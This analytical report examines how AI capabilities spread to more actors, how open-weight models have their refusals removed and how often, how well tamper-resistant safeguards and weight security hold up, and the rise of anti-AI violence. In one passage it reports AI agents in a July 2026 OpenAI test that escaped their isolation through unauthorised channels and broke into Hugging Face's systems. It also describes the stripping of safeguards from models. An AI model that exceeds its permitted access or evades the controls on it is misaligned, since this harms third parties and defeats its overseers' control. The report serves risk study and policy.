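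Suppose it costs $1 billion to train a model with some dangerous ability. If the cost falls by a factor of r each year, the time until it has fallen by a factor of F is ln F / ln r years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives the time for three rates:

| Yearly fall in cost | Until it costs $100 million | Until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 6x | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
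| 16x | 10 months | 2.5 years |

If one company spends $1 billion on each model and another spends $1 million, then at 3x a year the smaller company reaches the dangerous ability 6.3 years after the larger one. By then, the larger company's $1 billion pays for a training run that would have cost $1 trillion at the start. It still has a thousand times as much effective compute and a lead of 6.3 years. Faster progress would shorten the lead without changing the compute ratio. The lead matters less if extra compute eventually stops improving results, or if the danger comes from the fixed level of ability that both companies now have.

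The three rates come from studies that disagree. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the compute language models needed for a given performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, or fell nearly 3x a year. Their plausible range was five to 14 months, or 5.3x to 1.8x a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts results from many tests on one scale, gives higher estimates, which the 6x row represents. The 16x rate is the low end of the 16x to 60x range that Aaron Scher proposed on LessWrong in December 2025 for models released since 2023. He included improvements made after the first stage of training and warned that his quick analysis might contain major mistakes.

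Researchers also disagree about whether one rate applies to everybody. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues argue that much of the measured gain came from a change in neural network design that helps large models far more than small ones. If so, progress has been much slower for people with small budgets. All these estimates are about compute, so cheaper chips would make costs fall faster. Salaries and failed experiments would make the total cost higher than the table suggests.

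The rates depend partly on frontier research, so none would necessarily continue if people decided to stop it. Researchers often have to test a method on a large model to learn whether it works at that scale. Smaller developers make some of their gains by learning from larger models, and without new frontier models they would soon have less to learn from. People would keep the methods they already have, and chips might still get cheaper. If the price of computing halved every two years and nothing else improved, the fall from $1 billion to $1 million would take about 20 years.

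### Other routes of spread

Reductions in the compute needed for training seem too slow, on their own, to explain how closely open-weight models follow the leaders. In Epoch's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used about one-eleventh of GPT-5's estimated training compute, yet it scored 148 in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5 scored 150. If the compute needed to match a model fell 3x a year, a company with that disadvantage would be about 2.2 years behind. Even at 16x a year, it would be more than ten months behind. Epoch calls its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative, and public tests may overstate Kimi's abilities. Developers can also catch up by learning from the leaders.

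The simplest way to copy an AI developer's methods is to read what it publishes. In January 2025 DeepSeek described how it had trained R1 to reason by rewarding correct answers. Within days, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, had reproduced the basic effect on a number puzzle for about $30 of computing. This was a much smaller achievement than building R1, but it showed that the method worked elsewhere.

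People also take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. In 2025 Meta hired Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT, as chief scientist of its new AI laboratory. The laboratory's first model, released in April 2026, scored 155 on Epoch's index, only three points below the best model released the month before. Hiring was only part of the reason for that score, because Meta also spent enormous sums on chips. Some moves have led to accusations of theft. In an August 2025 lawsuit, Elon Musk's company xAI alleged that a former engineer had taken confidential files shortly after accepting a job at OpenAI.

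In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another's answers. The developer doesn't need access to the other model's weights, and the process can be cheap. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford and other institutions openly used only 1,000 examples from a Google model to improve an open-weight model's reasoning, training it for 26 minutes on 16 chips. The more important cases are only alleged. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* notes that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

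Imitation probably has limits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at hacking. This is plausible because American companies block many hacking requests, leaving few answers to imitate. Anthropic and others have also strengthened their defences against distillation, which could widen the Chinese lag to nine months, according to an estimate reported by Tom's Hardware.

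Stealing a model's weights would be the fastest way to get its capabilities if there were no open-weight equivalent. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed case, but in January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage for stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres. Such files can help a competitor build a data centre, but they do not give it a working model.

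Smuggled chips spread the ability to train models. The owner of a Texas company pleaded guilty in October 2025 in a scheme that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips to China and elsewhere. The news site The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was using smuggled chips of Nvidia's newest type, but this is unproven, and Nvidia said it had seen nothing to substantiate it. Chinese companies have also gained access to chips without smuggling, by renting them in data centres elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware reports that the US government has since tightened the rules on such rentals, and that Z.ai has allegedly delayed releases because it could not get enough chips.

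### How long defenders have

In an April 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposed the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. She argued that permanently preventing a capability from spreading would require increasingly intrusive controls, because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling. In her view, society could instead use this time to prepare, and frontier developers give early warning of what many others will be able to do later.

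For example, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from beginning to end by itself, and initially gave access only to selected defenders. Those defenders found more than 10,000 security flaws in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic. Fasano and colleagues write that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind by September, which makes the buffer about five months.

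Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in stressing the dangers of open ones. Barry's figures also suggest that GLM-5.3 had not caught up completely. The model appeared in August, so a lag of six to seven months would put it level with closed models from January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos. For hacking in general, a reasonable estimate of the lag is four to seven months, and longer before a similar ability runs on a home computer. AISI's warning applies here too, because nobody has shown that the lag is equally long for biology or persuasion.

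The public's time to prepare depends on when companies disclose new capabilities as well as on how fast others catch up, so it may be shorter than the technical lag. If a company keeps a capability secret for three months, rivals might reach it soon after the announcement, and only people inside the company would have had time to prepare. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models.

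Defenders also need time to get their fixes to users. Browser developers often publish the code that repairs a flaw before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the repair to find the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn such repairs for six releases of Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Finding flaws faster would not solve this problem unless updates also reached users faster.

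Open-weight models can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Delangue's point is strongest for software that updates automatically. Five months may be plenty for a browser company but far too little for a hospital with old equipment that is hard to replace.

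### What spreads slowly

Someone who copies a model's file gets the results of its training but not the means to train its successor. Training requires a huge cluster of advanced chips, wired together to work on one model. A hundred thousand chips that draw 700 watts each need 70 megawatts, about as much as 60,000 American homes, not counting cooling or networking. Such a site also needs a grid connection, which can take years to obtain. DeepSeek is trying to replace Nvidia's chips with ones from the Chinese company Huawei, but it has to adapt its software to them.

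Chips also limit what someone can do with a copied model. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a shortage of compute will hardly protect a badly defended company from a single attacker. But running a million copies at once, to do research or run a large organisation, would require an enormous data centre, which downloading the weights does not provide.

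Skilled teams take years to form. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* gives the company's skill as the simplest explanation for Z.ai's success. Z.ai started in 2019, and researchers at Tsinghua University released the first GLM model in 2021, well before ChatGPT. A new competitor can hire some of these people and read their papers, but it still has to learn how to keep a very large training run working.

The premise that more and more actors gain the ability is therefore well supported for capabilities that already exist, especially once someone has published the weights, but much weaker for the ability to advance the frontier. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai all had models near or above 150 on Epoch's index in May 2026, and each had built up its chips and staff over years. Governments know who these companies are, but they have no list of the people who have downloaded Kimi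 K3.

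## How safety controls are removed or fail

Some people who download open-weight models want them without refusals. They seldom have to remove the refusals themselves, because other people publish versions without them, usually labelled "uncensored". Bengio and colleagues warn that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, and several researchers have tried to count how often people remove them.

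### Counting uncensored models

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for names, tags and descriptions suggesting that someone had weakened or removed a model's safeguards. The search, which ended on 9 September 2025, found 8,608 entries from 1,303 accounts. These entries had 43.1 million downloads in total, not counting 837 for which the site gave no figure.

The uncensored models made up about 0.4 per cent of the more than two million models on Hugging Face at the time, and one ordinary model alone, from Alibaba, had 38.4 million downloads. Downloads also outnumber users, since people may download the same model again when they change machines. The search terms included "roleplay", so the total may contain some interactive fiction models that still refuse many requests, but it leaves out unlabelled models and those shared on other sites.

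10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) separates original uncensored models from repackaged copies, most of them compressed by other people to run on ordinary computers. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, 10a Labs found 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies on Hugging Face. It used OpenAI's GPT-5 to filter the search results, which removed 30 per cent of them as irrelevant, but no human checked the filtering. Sokhansanj's total mixes originals with copies, so the difference between that total and 10a Labs' count doesn't measure growth. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) began with 17,104 candidates and, according to 10a Labs, identified about 11,000 uncensored models. The exact number depends on the definition, but there are certainly thousands.

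Sokhansanj thought that growth was slowing in mid-2025, probably because fewer notable new models were coming out. Growth sped up again after November 2025, when a tool that automates most of the work of removing a model's refusals became popular. 10a Labs found that the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338. The number of accounts producing them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Removing refusals now takes much less knowledge of how neural networks work inside than it did before the tool appeared, so more people can do it.

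Deleting an uncensored model from a website achieves little once others have copied it. On average, each original has 2.4 compressed copies, often under other accounts and sometimes on other sites. Three accounts made 52 per cent of the copies. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but 10a Labs says copies of them remain elsewhere. Websites could still reduce the supply more by acting against a few prolific copiers than by pursuing a thousand producers. The effect would probably be temporary, because the copiers' work is largely automated and someone else could take it over.

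### What people do with them

Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models, and five unmodified ones for comparison, on 50 requests for things like election disinformation and help with crime. On average, the modified models complied at least partly with 80.0 per cent of the requests, and the unmodified ones with 19.2 per cent. One poorly trained model raised the unmodified average, and the other four averaged about 14 per cent. GPT-5 graded the answers. In a sample of 300, its grades matched Sokhansanj's 99.7 per cent of the time on whether a model had complied.

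Removing the refusals did not seem to ruin the models, since only about 3 per cent of their answers afterwards were errors or nonsense. Model size made no consistent difference to compliance, and some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion. However, the test measured whether the models complied, not how good their answers were, so useless advice on committing fraud would still have counted as compliance.

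To find out what people build with uncensored models, 10a Labs searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 programs that used or recommended one. General chatbots made up 37 per cent. GPT-5 classified 411 programs, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious, a category that includes hacking and fraud, and the rest as ambiguous. A malicious program on GitHub shows that someone intended harm or liked the idea of it, but not that anyone used the program to cause harm.

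Evidence of actual harm is thin, because people run these models on their own computers, where the developer cannot see how they are used. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that several people on the social network X said they had used such models to make pornography, and that a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used one to research explosives for an attack in the United States. Nobody seems to have verified the chat room claim. People can download the software from public sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, as WYSU (2026) points out, although Representative Andy Ogles said it was available on "kind of the black market" after members of Congress saw a demonstration in April 2026. Many users want it for harmless reasons, such as fiction or security research, and some object to the limits on principle.

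### Safeguards that survive retraining

Whoever runs an open-weight model can leave out the filters and monitoring, so a lasting safeguard has to be in the weights themselves and survive changes to them. Researchers call such safeguards tamper-resistant. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred steps of retraining, each a round of adjustments to the weights, were enough to undo earlier safeguards of this kind, and often far fewer were needed. Even retraining for a harmless purpose can weaken a model's refusals, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents may damage its safety training by accident. The likely reason is that training a finished model to refuse mostly hides what it knows without erasing it.

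O'Brien and colleagues therefore tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. They searched the training data for documents containing at least two terms from a list of those common in texts on dangerous biology. In the strictest version, they discarded every document they found, about 8 per cent of the total. In a milder version, they used a small AI model to review some of these documents and restored those it classified as harmless. The review took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on filtered and unfiltered data, and tested them with harmless questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons.

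The filtered models did about as well as the others on general tests. On biology questions that did not let them compare a list of possible answers, they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of this retraining, more than ten times as much as models with earlier defences. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid the best of the earlier defences.

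Ten thousand steps is still not much in absolute terms, since the retraining took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can do that could continue for longer, but they think good training material would be harder to obtain. The harmless questions and documents they used had cost other researchers over $200,000 to assemble, and dangerous ones would require rare expertise. If they are right, filtering would stop a hobbyist and might delay a small group, but a state laboratory that employs weapons scientists already has the expertise.

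Filtering also did not stop a model from answering the biology questions when it had the relevant text, as it would if it could search the web. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could read the same pages without the model, so the model might add little. A second defence, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics, helped with this problem, but no combination of defences they tested withstood every attack.

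They also suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in only a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or readiness to comply. If so, someone could still remove a filtered model's refusals, but the model would get the science wrong when it tried to help with a biological weapon. That would improve safety, but the benefit probably won't extend to hacking, which depends on programming skills that developers want their models to have. All the evidence comes from small models that were weak even for their size, and nobody has shown that filtering works as well on a model near the frontier.

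Later assessments are no more optimistic. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) ranks careful selection of training data as the safeguard currently hardest to remove, and says that making models reliably "unlearn" dangerous abilities still needs work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that no existing method gives reliable assurances. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) acknowledges that current safeguards typically fail against the full range of changes that users can make. Tse, Galeev and colleagues wrote it for the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and for Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3 and publishes model weights.

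Tse and colleagues advise developers to judge an open-weight model by the most harmful version a well-resourced team could make of it, and to withhold the weights if that version is unacceptable. They also recommend releasing models in stages. By its own account, Z.ai let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and published the weights last. This practice is sensible because it gives defenders time and lets the developer reconsider. But it works only before the weights are published, and every developer of a comparable model would have to do the same.

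### What protects a closed model

Anyone who wants to use a closed model without its controls can try to get round them while the model runs on the developer's servers, or can steal the weights. Attempts to get round the controls often succeed, and Tse and colleagues add that customers who pay to retrain a hosted model can sometimes override its refusals. But the developer still runs the model, so it can repair the weakness or close the account. Someone who steals the weights can do whatever the user of an open-weight model can.

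RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, is the standard work on preventing such theft. According to Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive helped to write it, the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack the weights. It also defines five security levels according to the attackers that a system could probably stop:

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
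|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

The levels are cumulative, so a data centre at level 3 should also stop amateurs and ordinary hackers. The top level is extremely demanding. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt in 2026 to set detailed requirements for it, describes attackers with "expertise years ahead of the public state of the art".

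Companies do not publicly state which security level they have reached, according to the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. She adds that some still keep weights on researchers' own machines as well as in data centres, though she expects this to become less common. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had strengthened its security against most attackers, including criminal groups, but not against the most sophisticated ones. This roughly corresponds to level 3. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends level 2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and level 4 for models that could automate AI research. These recommendations are not evidence that the security is in place, and neither company's statement is an independent audit.

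No theft has been confirmed, but one could have gone unnoticed. As SecurityWeek pointed out, a skilled intruder can copy the weights without changing the original, so the company may never find out. An intruder who wanted the controls to fail might alter the weights instead.

Protecting the weights would not protect the knowledge of how to make them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that this knowledge is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and that a spy could learn some of it from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. A rival that learned enough could train a similar model without the safety controls, though it would still need the chips.

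### Agents that exceed their limits

Safety controls can also fail without human tampering. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, chiefly an unreleased research model, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and its technical report claims that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack, but the isolation it relied on still failed. The behaviour had emerged in May, according to CyberScoop (2026), and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.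 Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so the account of the earlier months is largely the company's own. The incident falls short of Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control because OpenAI could still shut the models down. But it happened at one of the richest AI companies, which suggests that a closed model may exceed its limits without anyone intending it, even at a careful company.

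### How much harm follows

People already run models behind the frontier without safety controls. More than a thousand accounts have published models without these controls, and anyone with a suitable computer can run one. The third step of the inevitability argument, that some of those able to build unconstrained AI will want to, is therefore true if "unconstrained" means running a model without safety controls. But this gives little support to the claim that someone will build a system beyond anyone's control. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights makes loss of control more likely, so they left it out of their list of risks.

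The harm depends on what the models can do. The most common model size in Sokhansanj's data is about 8 billion parameters, which fits on a mid-range graphics card, while Kimi K3 is about 350 times as large. Because very large models are expensive to retrain and run, Tse and colleagues expect mostly well-resourced groups to misuse them. However, a group that removes the controls can publish the modified model, so others can use it without repeating the work.

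Tse and colleagues also argue that an open-weight model adds little risk if it only repeats what people can easily get elsewhere. This is probably true of most uncensored models today, but it will stop being reassuring if each release is somewhat more capable than the last. They cite evidence that removing safeguards adds more dangerous ability in larger models. Open-weight models match the frontier's hacking ability after roughly four to seven months, so what uncensored models can do next year depends largely on what closed models can do now.

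Some protections do not depend on the model refusing harmful requests. Companies that make DNA to order can check for dangerous sequences, and hospitals can keep backups offline to avoid having to pay a ransom. Bengio and colleagues list both as examples of measures that make society more resilient, but they found little concrete evidence of how well such measures work against harm from AI.

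## Ideological opposition to AI and to limits on AI

The computer scientist Hugo de Garis expected disagreement about AI to end in the deadliest war in history. In *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), he asked which species would dominate the planet and called for a world conference on the question. In about 2008, while directing a project to build an artificial brain at Xiamen University in China, he wrote *The Artilect War*, a paper explaining how he thought the war would start.

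"Artilect" is his word for an artificial intellect far beyond any human one. He estimated that a human brain processes about 10^16 bits a second, from a hundred billion neurons with ten thousand connections each, signalling about ten times a second. A hand-held machine that stored one bit on every atom could in theory process 10^40 bits a second, a trillion trillion times as many. He expected computers to store one bit per atom by about 2020, but they did not. He accepted that speed alone would not make a machine intelligent.

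De Garis predicted two main camps. The Cosmists would want to build artilects, almost as a religion. The Terrans would want to stop them, because artilects might come to see people as pests. A third group, the Cyborgs, would turn themselves into artilects by adding parts to their brains, and the Terrans would treat them as Cosmists. To the Terrans, killing a few million Cosmists would seem a lesser evil than risking the deaths of billions of people. They would have to attack before the artilects existed, because afterwards they would lose. The Cosmists would foresee this and arm themselves in advance. De Garis expected assassinations of company heads and arson at robot factories before the war itself began.

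De Garis estimated billions of deaths by extrapolating from the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars. Three wars are too few to establish a trend, and no war since 1945 has come close to fitting it. He also asked his audiences whether humanity should build artilects, and they usually split between 60/40 and 40/60, though people who attend such talks are not typical of the public. The writer Giulio Prisco thought that Cosmists would not start a war, because education and civilisation are making people gentler. Abbott (2012) criticises this faith in progress in *Transhumanism's Dark Side*. Prisco's argument also covers only the Cosmists, whereas de Garis expected the Terrans to strike first.

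The Cosmists in the paper argue that building artilects is inevitable "because we will choose to do it", but if it is a choice, people can also choose not to build them.

De Garis was right that some opponents of AI would turn to arson and attack company heads. But he expected most of the opposition to be about which species should rule the planet, while few people who object to AI today are thinking about that and many are concerned about their electricity bills.

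### Lawful opposition

The campaigners closest to the Terrans want a pause or a ban because they fear that AI will kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. PauseAI, a group founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a treaty that stops the training of the most powerful systems until people know how to build them safely. Stop AI, an American group, wants a permanent ban on AGI, and its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices.

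The belief that "someone else will" build AI is a reason against private violence, even for people who expect the worst. Killing one company's chief executive or burning its office would leave the danger almost unchanged if another company could easily replace it. Yudkowsky has argued on similar grounds that attacks by individuals would not stop AI, and that only an international agreement enforced by governments could. De Garis's Terrans, by contrast, took their belief that AI threatened everyone as a reason for violence.

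Workers and artists mostly want a say in how companies use AI. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days and won a contract under which studios cannot credit AI as a writer or require writers to use it. Thousands of musicians, actors and authors signed a statement in 2024 calling the unlicensed use of their works to train AI "a major, unjust threat to the livelihoods of the people behind those works". These demands would raise the cost of some AI products, but a company could meet all of them and still build a dangerous system.

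Fears that AI will take jobs have some basis. The Soufan Center (2025), a research group that studies political violence, cited a Stanford estimate that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other workers. The Stanford economists updated their estimate to 19 per cent in August 2026.

The largest opposition is local and directed at data centres. The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. The group collected posts about data centres from X and Reddit between July 2025 and July 2026. Most complaints concerned electricity or water. Noise came up less often, probably because it affects mainly the neighbours. Posts became much more frequent in April 2026 and remained so, peaking after events such as a congresswoman's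 visit to people in Georgia who blamed a Meta building site for dirty water. The findings from these posts depend on the researchers' search terms, and people who post on X and Reddit are not a representative sample of the public.

Opponents have already changed the law in several places. New York has adopted the first statewide moratorium in the United States on very large data centres, and voters in Monterey Park, California, permanently banned data centres from their city. Amsterdam has banned new ones until at least 2030. Germany allows new sites of more than 70 megawatts in only two places, because its grid is congested. These rules limit buildings and their use of power, but they do not regulate what a company may train inside a data centre or which safety controls it needs.

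Some residents have broken the law, usually in minor ways. Morales (2026), in *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far for protesting*, reported in August that most of the people arrested at data-centre protests had acted peacefully and broken what the article calls "petty rules". Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, describe arrests at public meetings and threats against local officials. In May the treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, resigned, citing death threats over a data centre there. Such threats are a security problem, unlike minor rule-breaking such as speaking for too long at a council meeting, although the people responsible for each may want to stop the same data centre.

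### Anti-technology extremism

Anti-technology extremism is the use or advocacy of violence or sabotage to stop or dismantle modern technology. *Stop the Machines* (Lubrano, 2025) traces three kinds of grievance through the history of resistance to technology. Material grievances concern livelihoods, as when the Luddites, English textile workers of the early nineteenth century, broke machines that threatened their trade. Ontological grievances concern what it is to be human, and include the feeling that technology cuts people off from nature and one another. Existential grievances concern survival, and according to Lubrano, the most violent ideas developed around these.

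All three grievances are common among peaceful people. Extremists add the belief that reform is hopeless and violence justified. Lubrano finds this belief in three currents, which otherwise have little in common:

- Insurrectionary anarchists think that a technological elite is building a "prison-society" of surveillance and control. They mostly use arson and sabotage against property, and usually try not to kill.
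- Eco-extremists side with wild nature against civilisation and don't hope for a better society. They approve of indiscriminate violence. A network of this kind killed a nanotechnology researcher in Mexico in 2011.
- Eco-fascists think that technology breaks a supposed bond between a race and its land. They favour mass violence, as in the 2019 shooting in El Paso, Texas, and also attack infrastructure.

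All three regard technology as a single machine that has absorbed society, so they see little point in banning one product. They expect a catastrophe to destroy the present order, and they act alone or in small cells. They admire Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people and injured 23 in bombings between 1978 and 1996. His manifesto called for a revolution against industrial society.

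Lubrano describes their strategy as accelerationist because they want to hasten the collapse of civilisation. In debates about AI, the word usually refers instead to people who want to speed up technology.

The three currents describe the European attacks fairly well, but some American attackers do not seem to belong to any of them. Lubrano's later analysis *War Against Technology* (2026) acknowledges that people with no known ties to an ideology or network have also committed such attacks. Lubrano's label describes these attackers' violence better than it explains their beliefs, because a person who fears that AI will cause human extinction may not want to abolish electricity, and a person who shoots at a councilman's house may object only to one building.

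He cites a possible explanation for such attacks. When an algorithm rejects a benefit claim or replaces a worker, it is often unclear who is responsible, so people may direct their anger at someone they can identify, such as a chief executive or a local official. This is plausible, but hundreds of millions of people have reasons to be anxious about AI and only a handful have attacked anyone, so the grievance alone explains very little about who becomes violent.

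The authorities may fail to distinguish opposition to AI from extremism. According to Gizmodo, Wired obtained more than a thousand pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and other American agencies. A growing number of these reports appear to connect anti-AI sentiment with possible domestic terrorism. Lubrano calls anti-technology extremists a fringe movement that ordinary policing and intelligence can contain. He warns that treating critics of technology as potential terrorists would support the extremists' claim that they live in a police state. It would also make lawful protest riskier, so some people might see less reason to stay within the law.

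### Opposition to limits

The people who oppose limits on AI are also divided, and few of them want a machine that nobody can control.

Accelerationists think that faster technological progress is the best way to improve human life. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI could prevent deaths from disease, accidents and war. Delay would lead to more deaths if AI turned out to be that useful. But the argument leaves out the chance that haste makes a catastrophe more likely, and human extinction would permanently end the benefits that a ten-year delay would only postpone.

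Andreessen writes in his manifesto that humans will always be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology". Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that began online in 2022, is less attached to humans. One of its founding texts, *Notes on e/acc Principles and Tenets*, declares "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". The movement's founders see the growth of intelligence as part of a physical tendency for matter to organise itself in ways that use more energy. Even if this tendency exists, it doesn't follow that people should help it along.

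Some people defend open-weight models on grounds of freedom. Eric Hartford, who has published many uncensored models, wrote in 2023, "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He compared a model that refuses requests to a knife that decides what its owner may cut. He also argued that most models had the values of the American companies that made them, and that people with other values should be able to build their own. The same year, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement that relied less on personal liberty and argued that openness lets independent researchers find flaws and prevents a few companies from controlling the technology.

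Hartford's argument is persuasive for a model that writes violent fiction, since its owner bears most of the consequences. It is much weaker for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the victims would not have agreed to the risk. Societies let people own kitchen knives but not nerve gas. The dispute is therefore partly a factual one about how dangerous a particular model is and how much it adds to what people can already do. Mozilla's argument supports publishing many models, but it does not show that every model is safe to publish.

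Successionists, who would welcome machines as humanity's heirs, are the closest real equivalent of the Cosmists. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" in the 1980s. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the method by which AI systems learn from rewards, argued in a 2023 talk that AI will inevitably take over from humanity and that "we should not resist succession". He thinks keeping more capable beings subservient would be both wrong and futile.

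Sutton's moral claim does not depend on his forecast. Resistance may be pointless if the succession is inevitable, but that would not make the succession good. Even if it would be good, people would still have reason to check that the successors had something worth valuing, such as experiences of their own, before handing over the world, and nobody yet knows how to check this.

The inevitability argument depends on some people being willing to build unconstrained AI. Hartford and others like him are willing, but only in the sense of building models without safety controls. Successionists are the clearest candidates to build a system beyond human control. They are few, though some are eminent researchers. Most accelerationists only want to remove legal limits and leave safety to companies.

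### Attacks since November 2025

*A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) divides anti-technology violence into attacks on infrastructure and attacks on people who represent technology. Both kinds have occurred since late 2025. Lubrano lists most of the European cases. Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), a Brazilian news report, gives the legal status of the two best-known American cases as of late October. KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* (2026) covers a later indictment in Arizona.

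| Date | Place | Event or allegation | Claim or outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Meudon, France | Arson at the construction site of an AI data centre | An anarchist cell claimed it | Lubrano |
| January 2026 | Berlin | Attack on power cables that cut off 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses | The Vulkangruppe, an anarchist network, claimed it | Lubrano |
| 3 April | Rome | Alleged preparation of attacks inspired by Kaczynski | Police arrested a 26-year-old | Lubrano |
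| 6 April | Indianapolis | 13 shots at a councilman's front door | No arrest by late October | Exame |
| 6–7 April | Pisa, Italy, and near Bourges, France | Incendiary devices at a research centre's construction site and at electrical facilities that supply arms factories | Anarchist cells claimed both | Lubrano |
| 10 April | San Francisco | Firebomb at Sam Altman's home, then threats at OpenAI's headquarters | The accused pleaded not guilty | Exame |
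| June | Washington | Alleged plot to kill senior officials at a sports event at the White House | The authorities stopped it | The Soufan Center |
| 21 June | Mesa, Arizona | Explosion and fire at a substation that serves data centres | Five felony charges, trial set for 10 March 2027 | KJZZ |

Shots hit the door of Indianapolis councilman Ron Gibson's home while he was asleep inside with his eight-year-old son. He had publicly supported a $500 million data centre in his district, and a city commission had approved its rezoning five days earlier. The attacker left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Police called the attack targeted, but nobody has identified the attacker, so the note is the main evidence of a motive.

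Four days later, prosecutors say, Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, threw a firebomb at Altman's house, setting fire to the gate. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters with kerosene, struck the glass doors with a chair and told guards he meant to burn the building and kill the people inside. According to Exame, he carried a document called *Your Last Warning*, which advocated killing the heads of AI companies and their investors and listed names and addresses. He faces state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, and federal charges involving explosives. Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two other people after a shot was fired near the same house. The two were held on suspicion of negligent discharge of a gun, which is not evidence of a political motive.

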